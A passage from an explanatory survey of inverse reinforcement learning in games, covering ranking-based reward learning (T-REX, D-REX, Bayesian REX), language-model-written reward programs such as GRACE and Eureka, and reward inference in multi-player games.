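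The expert was also modest, having trained for 10 million steps while the imitators trained for 50 million. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on games in which seeking novelty also earns points. Atari games often reward reaching new screens, so a curious agent scores well without knowing what the demonstrator wanted. If the demonstrator had a goal other than the score, as the tomato cook does, curiosity would not reveal it.

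### Searching for a better reward formula

GAIL and AIRL differ partly in how they turn the discriminator's output into a reward. Let $\ell = \log D - \log(1 - D)$, which is positive for steps that the expert takes more often than the learner and negative for steps it takes less often. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to search for a better reward formula. The model combined pairs of existing formulas, written as code, into new ones. The team trained an agent with each new formula, measured how closely its play matched the expert's, and kept the best formulas for the next round.

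The search took three hours and tried 200 formulas on Space Invaders from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The winner, which the team calls DAIL, is

$$r(\ell) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,\big(\tanh(\ell) + 1\big)$$

The formulas give quite different rewards for the same step:

| Method | Reward at $\ell = -2$ | At $\ell = 0$ | At $\ell = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
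| AIRL | −2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

During training, values near −2 came from almost random play. GAIL still gives a small reward for such play, while DAIL gives almost none. AIRL did badly on MinAtar, probably because most of its rewards were negative during training, so an agent could lose less by ending the game early. DAIL's rewards stay between 0 and 1.

On Space Invaders, DAIL's normalised score was 12.5% higher than GAIL's. DAIL also beat GAIL on the other two MinAtar games, Asterix and Breakout, with the team's standard method of restraining the discriminator. Its advantage depends on how the discriminator is restrained. DAIL did better overall under three of five settings, but lost to GAIL with no restraint. Chirra and colleagues have not tested DAIL on full Atari games. DAIL also shares GAIL's limitation as a way to infer goals, because once the learner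 matches the expert, $\ell$ is zero and every step earns the same reward of 0.25.

### Starting the reward from a clone

All these methods need a lot of practice. In several studies, starting from a cloned policy to reduce this hardly helped, because the policy got worse as soon as adversarial training began. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the reward network starts with random values, and training on those values pulls the clone away from the expert behavior it has learned.

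Their solution, CoPT-AIL, also takes the starting reward from the clone:

$$r_1(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s)$$

If the expert fits the maximum entropy model, the logarithm of the expert's policy is a shaped version of the true reward. Any two policies then differ in value by the same amount under both rewards, so the agent gets sound guidance from the start without knowing the true reward. The starting reward uses only the clone's one-step predictions, which stay accurate near the demonstrations even though the clone can drift into unfamiliar situations when it plays. For games with few enough situations to list, Xu and colleagues prove that the error from the starting reward shrinks as demonstrations are added.

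They compared three versions on eight simulated control tasks. Starting only the policy from the clone was about as slow as starting from nothing, and training was unstable on two tasks. Starting both the policy and the reward from the clone was faster and steadier. The tasks used measured features such as joint positions, not screen images, so the benefit for video games is untested. The starting reward depends on actions, as AIRL's unrestricted $f$ does. It could shorten practice in the original game, but after the buttons are swapped in the coin corridor, it would still give reward for pressing "right".

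## Learning from ranked play and comparisons

An agent that matches a player's feature counts, or that plays so a discriminator cannot tell the two apart, ends up about as good as the player. Suppose a cook records three games in the kitchen:

| Game | Soups served | Steps spent idle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 20 |

Maximum entropy IRL fits a reward under which the modelled cook averages two soups and 40 idle steps per game. Whenever the modelled cook idles less than that, the method raises the reward for idling. The learned reward explains the observed cook's habits but gives an agent no incentive to improve on them.

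Now suppose the cook adds that game C went better than B, and B better than A. A reward for soups explains this order, and so does a penalty for idling, or a mixture of the two. Under any of these rewards, an unplayed game with four soups and no idle steps would score higher than game C. The order also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would otherwise fit any recording. We can't tell from the order whether the cook cares about soups or about keeping busy, because the games with more soups also had fewer idle steps.

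### From a ranking to a reward

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method for games played from the screen. The method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), has four steps:

1. Rank the recordings from worst to best. The learner needs neither their scores nor the player's actions.
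2. Pick two recordings at random, cut a snippet from each, and label the snippet from the higher-ranked recording as the better one. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Train a network that gives each screen a reward, so that the better snippet of each pair gets the higher total.
4. Freeze the network and train a new agent on its rewards.

Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of snippet $\tau$, the model's probability that snippet $j$ is better than snippet $i$ is

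$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_j)}{\exp R(\tau_i) + \exp R(\tau_j)}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to a choice between two snippets. With totals of 3 and 1, the probability that the first is better is $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it is 0.13 if the first snippet came from the better game and 2.13 if it came from the worse one.

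Some labels are wrong because a poor game can contain a good stretch. On Atari, the team started the snippet from the better game no earlier than the snippet from the worse game. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one, and it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

Fitting the reward is a classification task that requires no practice in the game, so the agent has to train only once. In most of the Atari games, the two snippets being compared had the same length, so adding a constant to every screen's reward would raise both totals equally and leave the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether the average reward per screen is positive, which determines whether an agent should prolong the game. The team passed the network's output through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so the agent always received a positive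 reward for staying alive.

### Results on Atari

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations each. The demonstrators were early versions of a program that was learning from the true score, so most of the play was poor. The team ranked the demonstrations by true score. They covered the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't read them.

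In a second test, they paid crowd workers to watch pairs of the same recordings and pick the better one, after reading a short description of the game's goal. Six workers judged each pair, and the team kept the most common answer, dropping ties and pairs that most workers were unsure about. The agents' scores are averages over 30 games for the best of three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration | Agent, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels | Agent, crowd labels |
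|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, the T-REX agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. GAIL, which received only the best demonstrator's recordings, beat the average demonstration in only one game. Unlike the AIRL scores in Catcher and Enduro, the T-REX scores come from new agents trained on a frozen reward.

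The team also checked the rewards directly, by comparing predicted totals with true scores on games played far better than any demonstration. They agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left, a state none of the demonstrations had reached.

The other three games went less well. In Pong, the reward favoured long games without a clear winner, and the agent still lost on average. In Hero, which combines a maze with several goals, such as blowing up walls and rescuing people, the agent scored nothing. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, which no demonstration contained, so its high score is weak evidence of whether the reward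 was right.

With crowd labels, the agent still beat the best demonstration in five games. Label accuracy predicted the result poorly. The agent beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider with labels that were 63% accurate, but played worse than the best demonstration in Pong with labels that were 80% accurate. In a more controlled test on a simulated one-legged robot, the team swapped neighbouring recordings in the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs.

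The method also worked on some human play. The agent learned from 12 novice recordings per game, taken from the Atari Grand Challenge collection and ranked by score. It reached 6,869 in Q\*bert against the best novice's 875, and 20,000 in Video Pinball against 4,210. It also beat the best novice in Space Invaders. But it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had 2,600, and less than half the best novice's score in Ms. Pac-Man. Like Hero, these two games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several goals.

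Ranking takes little work. Twelve recordings need at most 66 comparisons, while an earlier Atari method by Ibarz and colleagues used 3,400, collected as the agent trained. For robots, the team also tried replacing the ranking with the order in which a learning program had produced the recordings, assuming that later play was better, and got similar results in most cases. A game that stores a player's history could supply the same kind of ranking if the player was improving and kept the same goal.

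The goal T-REX infers depends on who or what ranks the games. If the tomato cook's games are ranked by score, T-REX will learn to avoid tomatoes, but if the cook ranks them, it can learn that the cook wants to make tomato soup.

### Making a ranking out of noise

Players rarely rank their games, and recordings of similar quality are hard to rank. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) generate the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), trains a clone on unranked recordings and then has it play with increasing noise. At noise level $\epsilon$, the clone takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the action it would normally choose otherwise. On Atari, the clone played 20 games at each of five noise levels, from 0.02 to 1. D-REX ranks games with less noise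 higher and passes the ranking to T-REX.

In the kitchen, noise would make soups rarer and wasted steps more common, so the fitted reward would favour soups and penalise waste. A feature equally common at every noise level would get little weight.

D-REX assumes that the clone plays clearly better than random and that more noise makes it play worse. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability $c$ in a game with many actions. With noise, it picks a wrong one with probability

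$$1 - c(1 - \epsilon)$$

For $c = 0.6$, this rises from 40% without noise to 70% at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 100% at $\epsilon = 1$. The formula counts wrong actions, but not lost points. In the team's tests on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, average scores fell almost steadily as noise increased. This may not hold in more complex games. In Minecraft, for example, a clone that falls into lava at every noise level above 0.25 would give no useful ranking of those levels.

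Adding noise also cannot reveal a consistent bad habit. If the cook always takes the long way round the counter, the clone does too, and noise makes the detour less common. The detour is then more common in the higher-ranked play, so D-REX treats it as a sign of good play. D-REX should therefore be better at removing occasional slips than at correcting habits.

Brown, Goo and Niekum gave D-REX ten demonstrations per Atari game from a partly trained program. They also trained agents on a reward of 1 per timestep, to check whether D-REX had learned anything beyond staying alive:

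| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −10 | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on both robots and in every game except Pong. But the survival reward, which contains no information about the demonstrator, also beat the best demonstration in three games. T-REX's demonstrations were weaker, so the survival reward beat the best of them in five of the seven games. Beating a poor demonstrator is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred the goal. The results in Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing, because an agent can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing, and the survival reward earned almost no points in them.

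D-REX agents sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards, so the team added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them lowest. This would be a mistake in a game where waiting is sometimes the best move.

### When an agent can beat its demonstrator

The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement. Let $J^*$ be the best possible expected return under the true reward and $J_D$ the demonstrations' average return. Let $e$ be the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, and $d$ the largest difference between the new agent and the best policy in any discounted feature total. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, the agent beats the demonstrations' average whenever

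$$J^* - J_D > d + \frac{2e}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best return by more than 2 plus whatever shortfall $d$ allows for. A poor demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, and small reward errors matter more when the agent looks far ahead. A researcher can't check the condition in practice, since $e$ depends on the unknown true reward.

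Rankings narrow the set of rewards that fit. If $\Phi_i$ and $\Phi_j$ are the feature totals of two games and $j$ is better, the weights $w$ must satisfy $w \cdot (\Phi_j - \Phi_i) > 0$, which excludes half of all possible weights. If each comparison independently excluded half of what was left, seven comparisons would leave less than 1%. But real comparisons often overlap in what they exclude. For example, each step up in the cook's ranking adds one soup and removes 20 idle steps, so all three comparisons exclude the same half.

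### Keeping many rewards instead of one

When several rewards fit the ranking, T-REX returns only one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead. Earlier Bayesian IRL methods did this too, but they had to solve the game for every candidate reward, which rules out games played from screen images.

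Bayesian REX uses the Bradley-Terry formula to score each candidate reward. It first trains a network to describe each screen by a short list of features, then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features, so it needs to calculate each recording's feature totals only once. The program then repeatedly proposes a small change to the weights and compares how well the old and new weights explain the ranking. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse fit, so over time it visits each set of weights in proportion to its probability. A laptop can sample 100,000 rewards this way in five minutes.

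These samples can expose a policy that exploits an error in the reward. Suppose an agent paces around the kitchen without ever standing still or serving a soup. It scores better than game C if the reward penalizes idling, but worse than game A if the reward is for serving soups. T-REX might happen to learn the idling penalty and assign the agent a high return. Bayesian REX can calculate the agent's return under every sampled reward and report a value that the return exceeds in, say, 95% of them. That lower bound would be low if enough of the samples rewarded soups.

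Agents trained with Bayesian REX did better than T-REX agents on three of five Atari games. The confidence bounds depend on the assumptions that the frozen features can express the true reward and that the Bradley-Terry model describes how the ranking arose. If the features leave out tomatoes, every sampled reward will be wrong about the tomato cook, and the bound can be wrong even when its stated confidence level is high.

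### Combining comparisons with demonstrations

A researcher may have both kinds of data: a few recordings of good play and some comparisons of the agent's own attempts. The usual approach fits a reward to the demonstrations first and then adjusts it to the comparisons, which can erase what it learned from the demonstrations. Brown, Ek and Mullins instead express everything as "this play is better than that play" and fit it all at once. Their method, LEOPARD, assumes that good demonstrations are better than anything the agent does and that demonstrations of failure are worse. For each piece of play $\tau_i$, it raises the probability

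$$\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_i))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau_i)) + \sum_{k} \exp(\beta R(\tau_k))}$$

where the sum covers all the play known to be worse than $\tau_i$. With a single worse alternative and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If a demonstration has a total of 3 and the agent's three attempts have totals of 1, 1 and 0, the probability is 0.76. The loss also includes a penalty for rewards that jump between neighbouring timesteps, which makes the reward easier for an agent to follow. LEOPARD alternates between fitting the reward and training the agent for eight rounds, with new comparisons in each.

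The team tested it on two simulated robots, a grid with a cliff, and Lunar Lander, a simple landing game. Programs supplied the comparisons as well as the demonstrations. When LEOPARD received several kinds of data, it got proportionally less of each. The table gives average true scores:

| Data | Half-Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
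| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
| Best competing method, comparisons and good demonstrations | 1,540 | 1 | −684 | 150 |

Given the same two kinds of data, LEOPARD clearly outperformed its competitors. The evidence that mixing data types helps is weaker, because comparisons and good demonstrations together beat the better of the two alone in only two environments, and by less than the statistical uncertainty. The Cliff Walking scores leave out runs with extreme losses, which made up as many as 3 of LEOPARD's 16 runs. None of the environments resembles a full video game.

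LEOPARD is also less suited than T-REX to beating a demonstrator. It still ranks the demonstrations above the agent's play after the agent has surpassed them, so fitting the reward to that ranking would then push it in the wrong direction. Comparisons of the agent's own attempts could only partly counteract this.

### Where correct comparisons mislead

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a T-REX-style fit can learn a bad reward even when every comparison is correct. Its example has one decision with three actions. The first action is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. A good demonstrator always takes the first action, two middling ones usually take the second and occasionally the first, and a bad one always takes the third. The comparisons rank the good and middling demonstrators above the bad one, but don't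 rank the good one above the middling ones.

The learner has one unit of reward to divide among the actions. If the middling demonstrators take the best action 1% of the time, giving that action the whole unit yields a log-likelihood of −1.69. Giving it to the second action yields −1.33, because that explains two of the three comparisons well. Maximizing the likelihood therefore assigns the reward to the second action, and an agent trained on the result earns nothing. Adding the missing comparisons, which a complete ranking includes, would help. The risk is greater with crowd labels, where uncertain pairs drop out.

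Kim and colleagues propose keeping every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best play by no more than a stated amount. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it stayed at about 0.55. They left the ranking method out of the published comparison because it had done worse than both. The setting puts rankings at a disadvantage, since the demonstrators differ more in what they know than in how good they are. The new method requires someone to supply a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short.

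Another weakness of a frozen reward, in both T-REX and D-REX, is that an improving agent can reach situations the reward network has never seen. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps updating its reward with the agent's play. The method starts from unranked recordings by several demonstrators and trains a network to predict who produced each step. It uses the differences between demonstrators to estimate each one's skill and the quality of each step, with at least one answer from an expert to establish which steps are the good ones. In simulated control tasks where only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps were good, it performed about as well as methods trained on the good steps alone. Those tasks use measured features, so the results don't show whether the method would work from a game's screen.

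## Having a language model write the reward as a program

T-REX and most other deep methods store the reward in a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights whether the reward is for soups or for keeping busy. A short program is easier to read, and many of the goals people set themselves in play can be written as one. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) takes single-player games that people invented and represents each as a program that scores a recording of play.

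*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), short for "generating rewards as code", uses a large language model to infer such programs from demonstrations. The method first appeared in October 2025.

### How the search works

GRACE starts with two sets of recordings: expert play and random play. It then works as follows:

1. The language model reads some of the recordings and writes several candidate reward functions in Python. Each should give high rewards to expert states and low ones to the rest.
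2. The search runs every candidate on the recordings and scores how well it separates the two kinds of state, using the loss that trains AIRL's discriminator.
3. The search picks candidates to rewrite, favouring those with high scores. For each one, the language model receives the code, some states that the code got wrong and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
4. The search keeps the best 20 of the old and new candidates and returns to step 3, for up to 100 rounds.
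5. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the best reward. The agent's play joins the negative examples, and the search resumes.

Steps 3 and 4 are an evolutionary search, which varies good candidates and discards bad ones. GRACE needs this kind of search because gradient methods cannot adjust a program's text in small steps.

Step 5 can expose errors that random play does not. If the program rewards standing beside a door, the trained agent will stand there, and the next round can correct the program. But once the agent plays well, its successes also count as negative examples. The team used this step only on simulated robots, and changed the reward only when it scored poorly on the new play. Their game results come from the first four steps.

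Sometimes a reward separates the recordings but gives an agent too little guidance. The team then shows the language model whole expert games, with the reward at every step, and asks for a version that rises steadily. On a level where the agent has to open two doors, the agent learned much faster with the revised reward and performed much better at the end.

### Results in BabyAI

BabyAI is a collection of small grid levels, each with a written instruction such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, three of which they designed themselves, and took expert play from a program that solves the levels optimally. The game state has three numbers for each grid cell, which give the type of object, its colour and details such as whether a door is locked.

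The accuracy test used eight expert and eight negative games per level. On all 20 levels, the best program gave every expert state a higher reward than every negative state, including in hundreds of games that the search had not used.

This test is easier than it sounds. BabyAI levels end on success, so the team counted only the last state of each expert game as an expert state. This gave the learner labeled success states, which it only had to describe. A kitchen or a Minecraft village has no ending that marks success, although GRACE can use the language model to pick out the goal states.

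For a harder test, the team trained new agents on the finished rewards for 10 million steps. They compared these agents with others trained on the true reward and with GAIL, which received 2,000 expert games per level. The table gives success rates for some of the levels:

| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 games | GRACE, 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
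| Go to a door | 74% | 37% | 99% |
| Pick up an object | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Move two balls to the correct rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Several tasks with a single reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 levels and at least as well as the true reward on 16. It can beat the true reward because that reward is given only for success, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress toward it. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's reward network took images as input, whereas GRACE's programs read the object codes directly.

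The results on the new levels are less encouraging. On two of them, even the true reward produced almost no successes, so the scores are weak evidence about GRACE. On the level with the matching door, GRACE's reward separated the recorded states perfectly but led to less than half as many successes as the true reward. It may have given too little guidance, or it may have given credit for situations that no recording contained.

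### Phones, cost and readable game state

The team also tried GRACE on AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, using human recordings of three tasks in the Clock app. It needed only 8 to 12 demonstrations per task, and the rewards again perfectly separated the demonstrations from the negative examples. But the negative examples came from other apps, so a program could reject many of them just by recognising that they weren't in the Clock app.

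The search requires many calls to the language model, and took about 2,000 for each simulated-robot task. Scoring a candidate takes little computation by comparison, because it only involves running the candidate on the recordings.

A more serious limit is that the programs need a readable game state. In BabyAI they read object codes, and on the phone they read a text description of the screen. Code that recognises a cat from pixels is far harder to write, so Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the programs call existing image-recognition networks. Long lists of numbers also cause trouble. On the simulated humanoid, GRACE scored 5,809 with GPT-4o, while GAIL scored 6,521 with 200 demonstrations.

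A game's developer can usually supply its internal state, but this may still be too detailed for a language model to interpret. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) address this problem in physics games by evolving small programs that detect events, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle, in the simulator's raw numbers. The language model can then use these events to turn a goal stated in plain language into a reward program.

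### What an inspector can catch

Suppose a search like GRACE's received recordings of the tomato cook and produced this program:

```python
def reward(state):
    total = 0
    if state["just_served"] == "tomato soup":
        total += 20
    if state["holding"] == "tomato":
        total += 1
    return total
```

The program fits the recordings well, because the cook often holds a tomato and a random player rarely does. But it rewards every timestep spent holding a tomato. If a soup takes 40 timesteps and the cook holds a tomato for 15 of them, the cook gets a total reward of 35, while an agent that picks up a tomato and stands still for 40 timesteps gets 40.

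An inspector can find this error by reading the code and fix it by awarding the extra point only when a tomato goes into the pot. A neural network could contain the same error, but the inspector would have to find it by testing many situations or training an agent. The program also has no rule about onions, so the inspector might ask the cook whether onion soup is worthless to them or just less valuable.

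One of GRACE's BabyAI programs had a similar weakness. An early version gave the full reward whenever the target object had disappeared from the grid, treating this as a pickup. The later version gives it only when the target is directly in front of the agent.

Such errors are common. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined rewards that a language model wrote for MiniGrid, a family of similar grid games. The two main faults were small bonuses that an agent could accumulate without completing the task, as with the tomato, and misreadings of the game's data. On a level with lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time with the game's own reward but only 38% with rewards the model wrote in one attempt.

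### Readable code with the wrong goal

Readable code can still be hard to understand. Sapora and colleagues print a reward that GRACE found for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It adds and subtracts multiples of numbered measurements, with no mention of running or falling. The code penalises negative values of feature 0, even though a comment in it describes a strong bonus for them. A value of −1 contributes −2.5 to the reward, while +1 contributes −2.

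Someone who trusted the program's comments would get this backwards. The problem would not show up in the agents' scores either, because GRACE's agents averaged 2,143 on Hopper with GPT-4o, close to the 2,212 of agents trained on the true reward. The program lists statistical differences between expert states and other states, much as a discriminator does, and the robot's goal is hard to see in it.

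A reward program can be easy to read and still encode the wrong goal. In the coin corridor, a program that rewards reaching the coin and one that rewards reaching the rightmost cell both separate the demonstrations from other play. GRACE made this kind of mistake. On the level with two doors, it often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. On the level with two balls, some of its programs rewarded the agent for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere.

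The team notes that a suitable negative example easily fixes these errors, but someone has to notice them first. An inspector who knows the intended goal can do this by reading the code. Reading the code helps less when the goal is what the researcher wants to find out. For example, an inspector who assumed that everyone in the kitchen plays for points might wrongly change the tomato cook's program to reward onion soup.

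### Starting from a description instead of play

Most research on reward programs starts from a goal already stated in words. The best-known example is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 received a written description of a task and the simulator's source code without the reward. It wrote 16 candidate rewards, and reinforcement learning trained an agent on each one. Eureka then scored the agents by the true measure of success and prompted GPT-4 to improve the best candidate, using a summary of how training had gone.

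Eureka tried up to 400 rewards per task, over five runs of five rounds each. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated-robot tasks. *SCALAR* (2026) similarly uses a language model to write rewards for individual skills in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting.

Eureka solves a different problem from IRL. It needs a person to state the goal and a way to measure success, and it searches for a reward that helps an agent learn. Given the rules of the kitchen game, it might write an excellent reward for onion soup, but it could not discover that a particular cook prefers tomatoes. GRACE needs no measure of success and can, in principle, find a goal that nobody has described.

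*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches, using a task description and a single expert recording. It ranks candidate rewards without training an agent, by checking how often the expert's recording earns more than other recordings of unknown quality, and more than copies of itself with added noise. If the expert's recording earns more in 90% of the first comparisons and 80% of the second, the candidate scores 0.85. Like D-REX, the method can reward an expert's habits as if they were goals. The team tested it on simulated robots.

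Feedback from training can improve a reward written from a description, but how much is uncertain. On a MiniGrid level with a key and a door, Wang and colleagues raised the success rate from 2.3% with the game's own reward to 97.6% by having the model revise its program after short training runs. Much of the improvement over a single attempt came from including a list of common errors in the prompt. When both the single attempt and the revised program had that list, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision.

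### Inferred from play or recalled from training

A game's goal may already be in a language model's training data. BabyAI's code is public, so Sapora and colleagues added new levels, but these still use familiar objects and rules, such as keys that open doors. When GRACE had to find a single reward for several tasks, the reward program also received each level's instruction. One of the published programs finds its target by searching the instruction for words such as "red" and "ball", so the demonstrations only had to show what counts as reaching it.

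Accuracy rose as the number of recorded expert games increased from one to eight. One early program had the wrong code for yellow and no rule for boxes, and the search used the recordings to fix both.

Research on other uses of language models is mixed on how much they rely on memory. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often recognised a disguised version of tic-tac-toe from its rules, but they played about equally well when the disguise made the game harder to recognise. *LLM-Explorer* (2025), which uses a language model to guide an agent's exploration, worked less well when the model received only the task's name instead of a description. This suggests that the model did not rely on memory alone, since the name should then have been enough.

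The most relevant evidence comes from *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026), whose method uses no demonstrations. A language model wrote ten candidate rewards for each of several grid games and a simulated robot task, without a task description or access to the score. After agents were trained on these rewards, a model that can interpret images judged which agent in each pair of recordings had done better. The method then revised or dropped the weaker rewards.

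The judge picked the agent with the higher success rate in 94% of the comparisons where the rates differed. Of the 11 rewards the system accepted as solving a task, 10 passed a check against the true score.

The model could apparently guess much of what the designers wanted from the agents' behaviour and general knowledge about games. Triantafyllidis and colleagues had randomised the layouts and changed the original games to make memorised answers less useful, but general knowledge of what keys and doors are for still helps a lot. GRACE's success on similar levels is therefore weak evidence that it can infer an unfamiliar goal from play.

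A stronger test would use demonstrators who ignore the usual goal, such as a player who collects keys and never opens a door. The language model's general knowledge would then suggest the wrong reward, and only the recordings could correct it.

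## Inferring rewards in games with several players

A player's moves depend on the other players as well as the player's own goal. Suppose a cook stands still beside a finished soup because their partner is on the way with a dish. If the learner models the partner as wandering at random, the wait looks pointless, and the learner may infer a reward for standing still. A reward for served soups explains the same wait once the learner models what the partner usually does. IRL therefore needs an assumption about the other players. A researcher can treat them as part of the environment, or assume that all the players have adjusted to one another and reached an equilibrium.

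### Treating other players as part of the environment

The simpler approach turns the problem back into a one-player game. If the partner takes action $b$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_p(b \mid s)$, the recorded cook faces the transitions

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_p(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The partner is then another source of randomness, and all the single-player methods apply. The researcher can estimate $\pi_p$ by cloning the partner's recorded play, or use the partner's code if the partner is a program.

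This works as long as the partner keeps playing the same way. If the recorded cook never left an onion on the counter, the recordings don't show what the partner would do with one, and a human partner might change their whole routine. The problem is worse when the researcher wants to infer every player's reward, because training then changes all the policies at once and each agent practises in an environment that keeps changing. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason not to apply single-player IRL to each player separately.

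### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the Boltzmann rule and judges every action by its average payoff against what the others actually do. Take a game with one simultaneous move, in which player A's gain is always player B's loss. Let $Q(a,b)$ be the amount A wins from B when they play $a$ and $b$, and let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities with which A and B choose their actions. In equilibrium,

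$$\mu(a) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_b \nu(b)\, Q(a,b)\Big), \qquad \nu(b) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_a \mu(a)\, Q(a,b)\Big)$$

Suppose the actions are heads and tails, and A picks heads 70% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, this implies that A's average reward is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher for heads than for tails, given how B plays.

This advantage does not tell us what a win on heads is worth. Suppose A wins $h$ points if both players pick heads, $t$ points if both pick tails, and nothing otherwise. If B picks heads 80% of the time, each player's choices give one equation:

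$$0.8h - 0.2t = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$$

$$-0.7h + 0.3t = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$$

The solution is $h \approx 5.3$ and $t \approx 17.0$. A win on tails is worth about three times as much to A as a win on heads, even though A usually picks heads. B avoids tails because B loses more there, so A would rarely get a match by picking tails. A learner that ignored B would probably infer that A values a win on heads more.

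The calculation assumes that A knows how often B picks heads. If A picked heads because of a mistaken belief about B, the calculation would produce the wrong payoffs.

### When play determines the payoffs

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, worked out when such equations have only one solution. They assume that $\beta$ is known, that one player's gain is the other's loss, and that the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If A has $m$ actions and B has $n$, comparing each action with a reference action gives $m - 1$ equations for A and $n - 1$ for B. Collect these in a matrix $M$ with one row per equation and one column per weight. The play determines the weights uniquely if and only if

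$$\operatorname{rank}(M) = d$$

This requires at least as many equations as weights, so $d$ can be at most $m + n - 2$. In the game of heads and tails, at most two payoffs can be unknown. If the payoffs for mismatched coins were also unknown, there would be four unknowns but only two equations, and no amount of recorded play could determine them.

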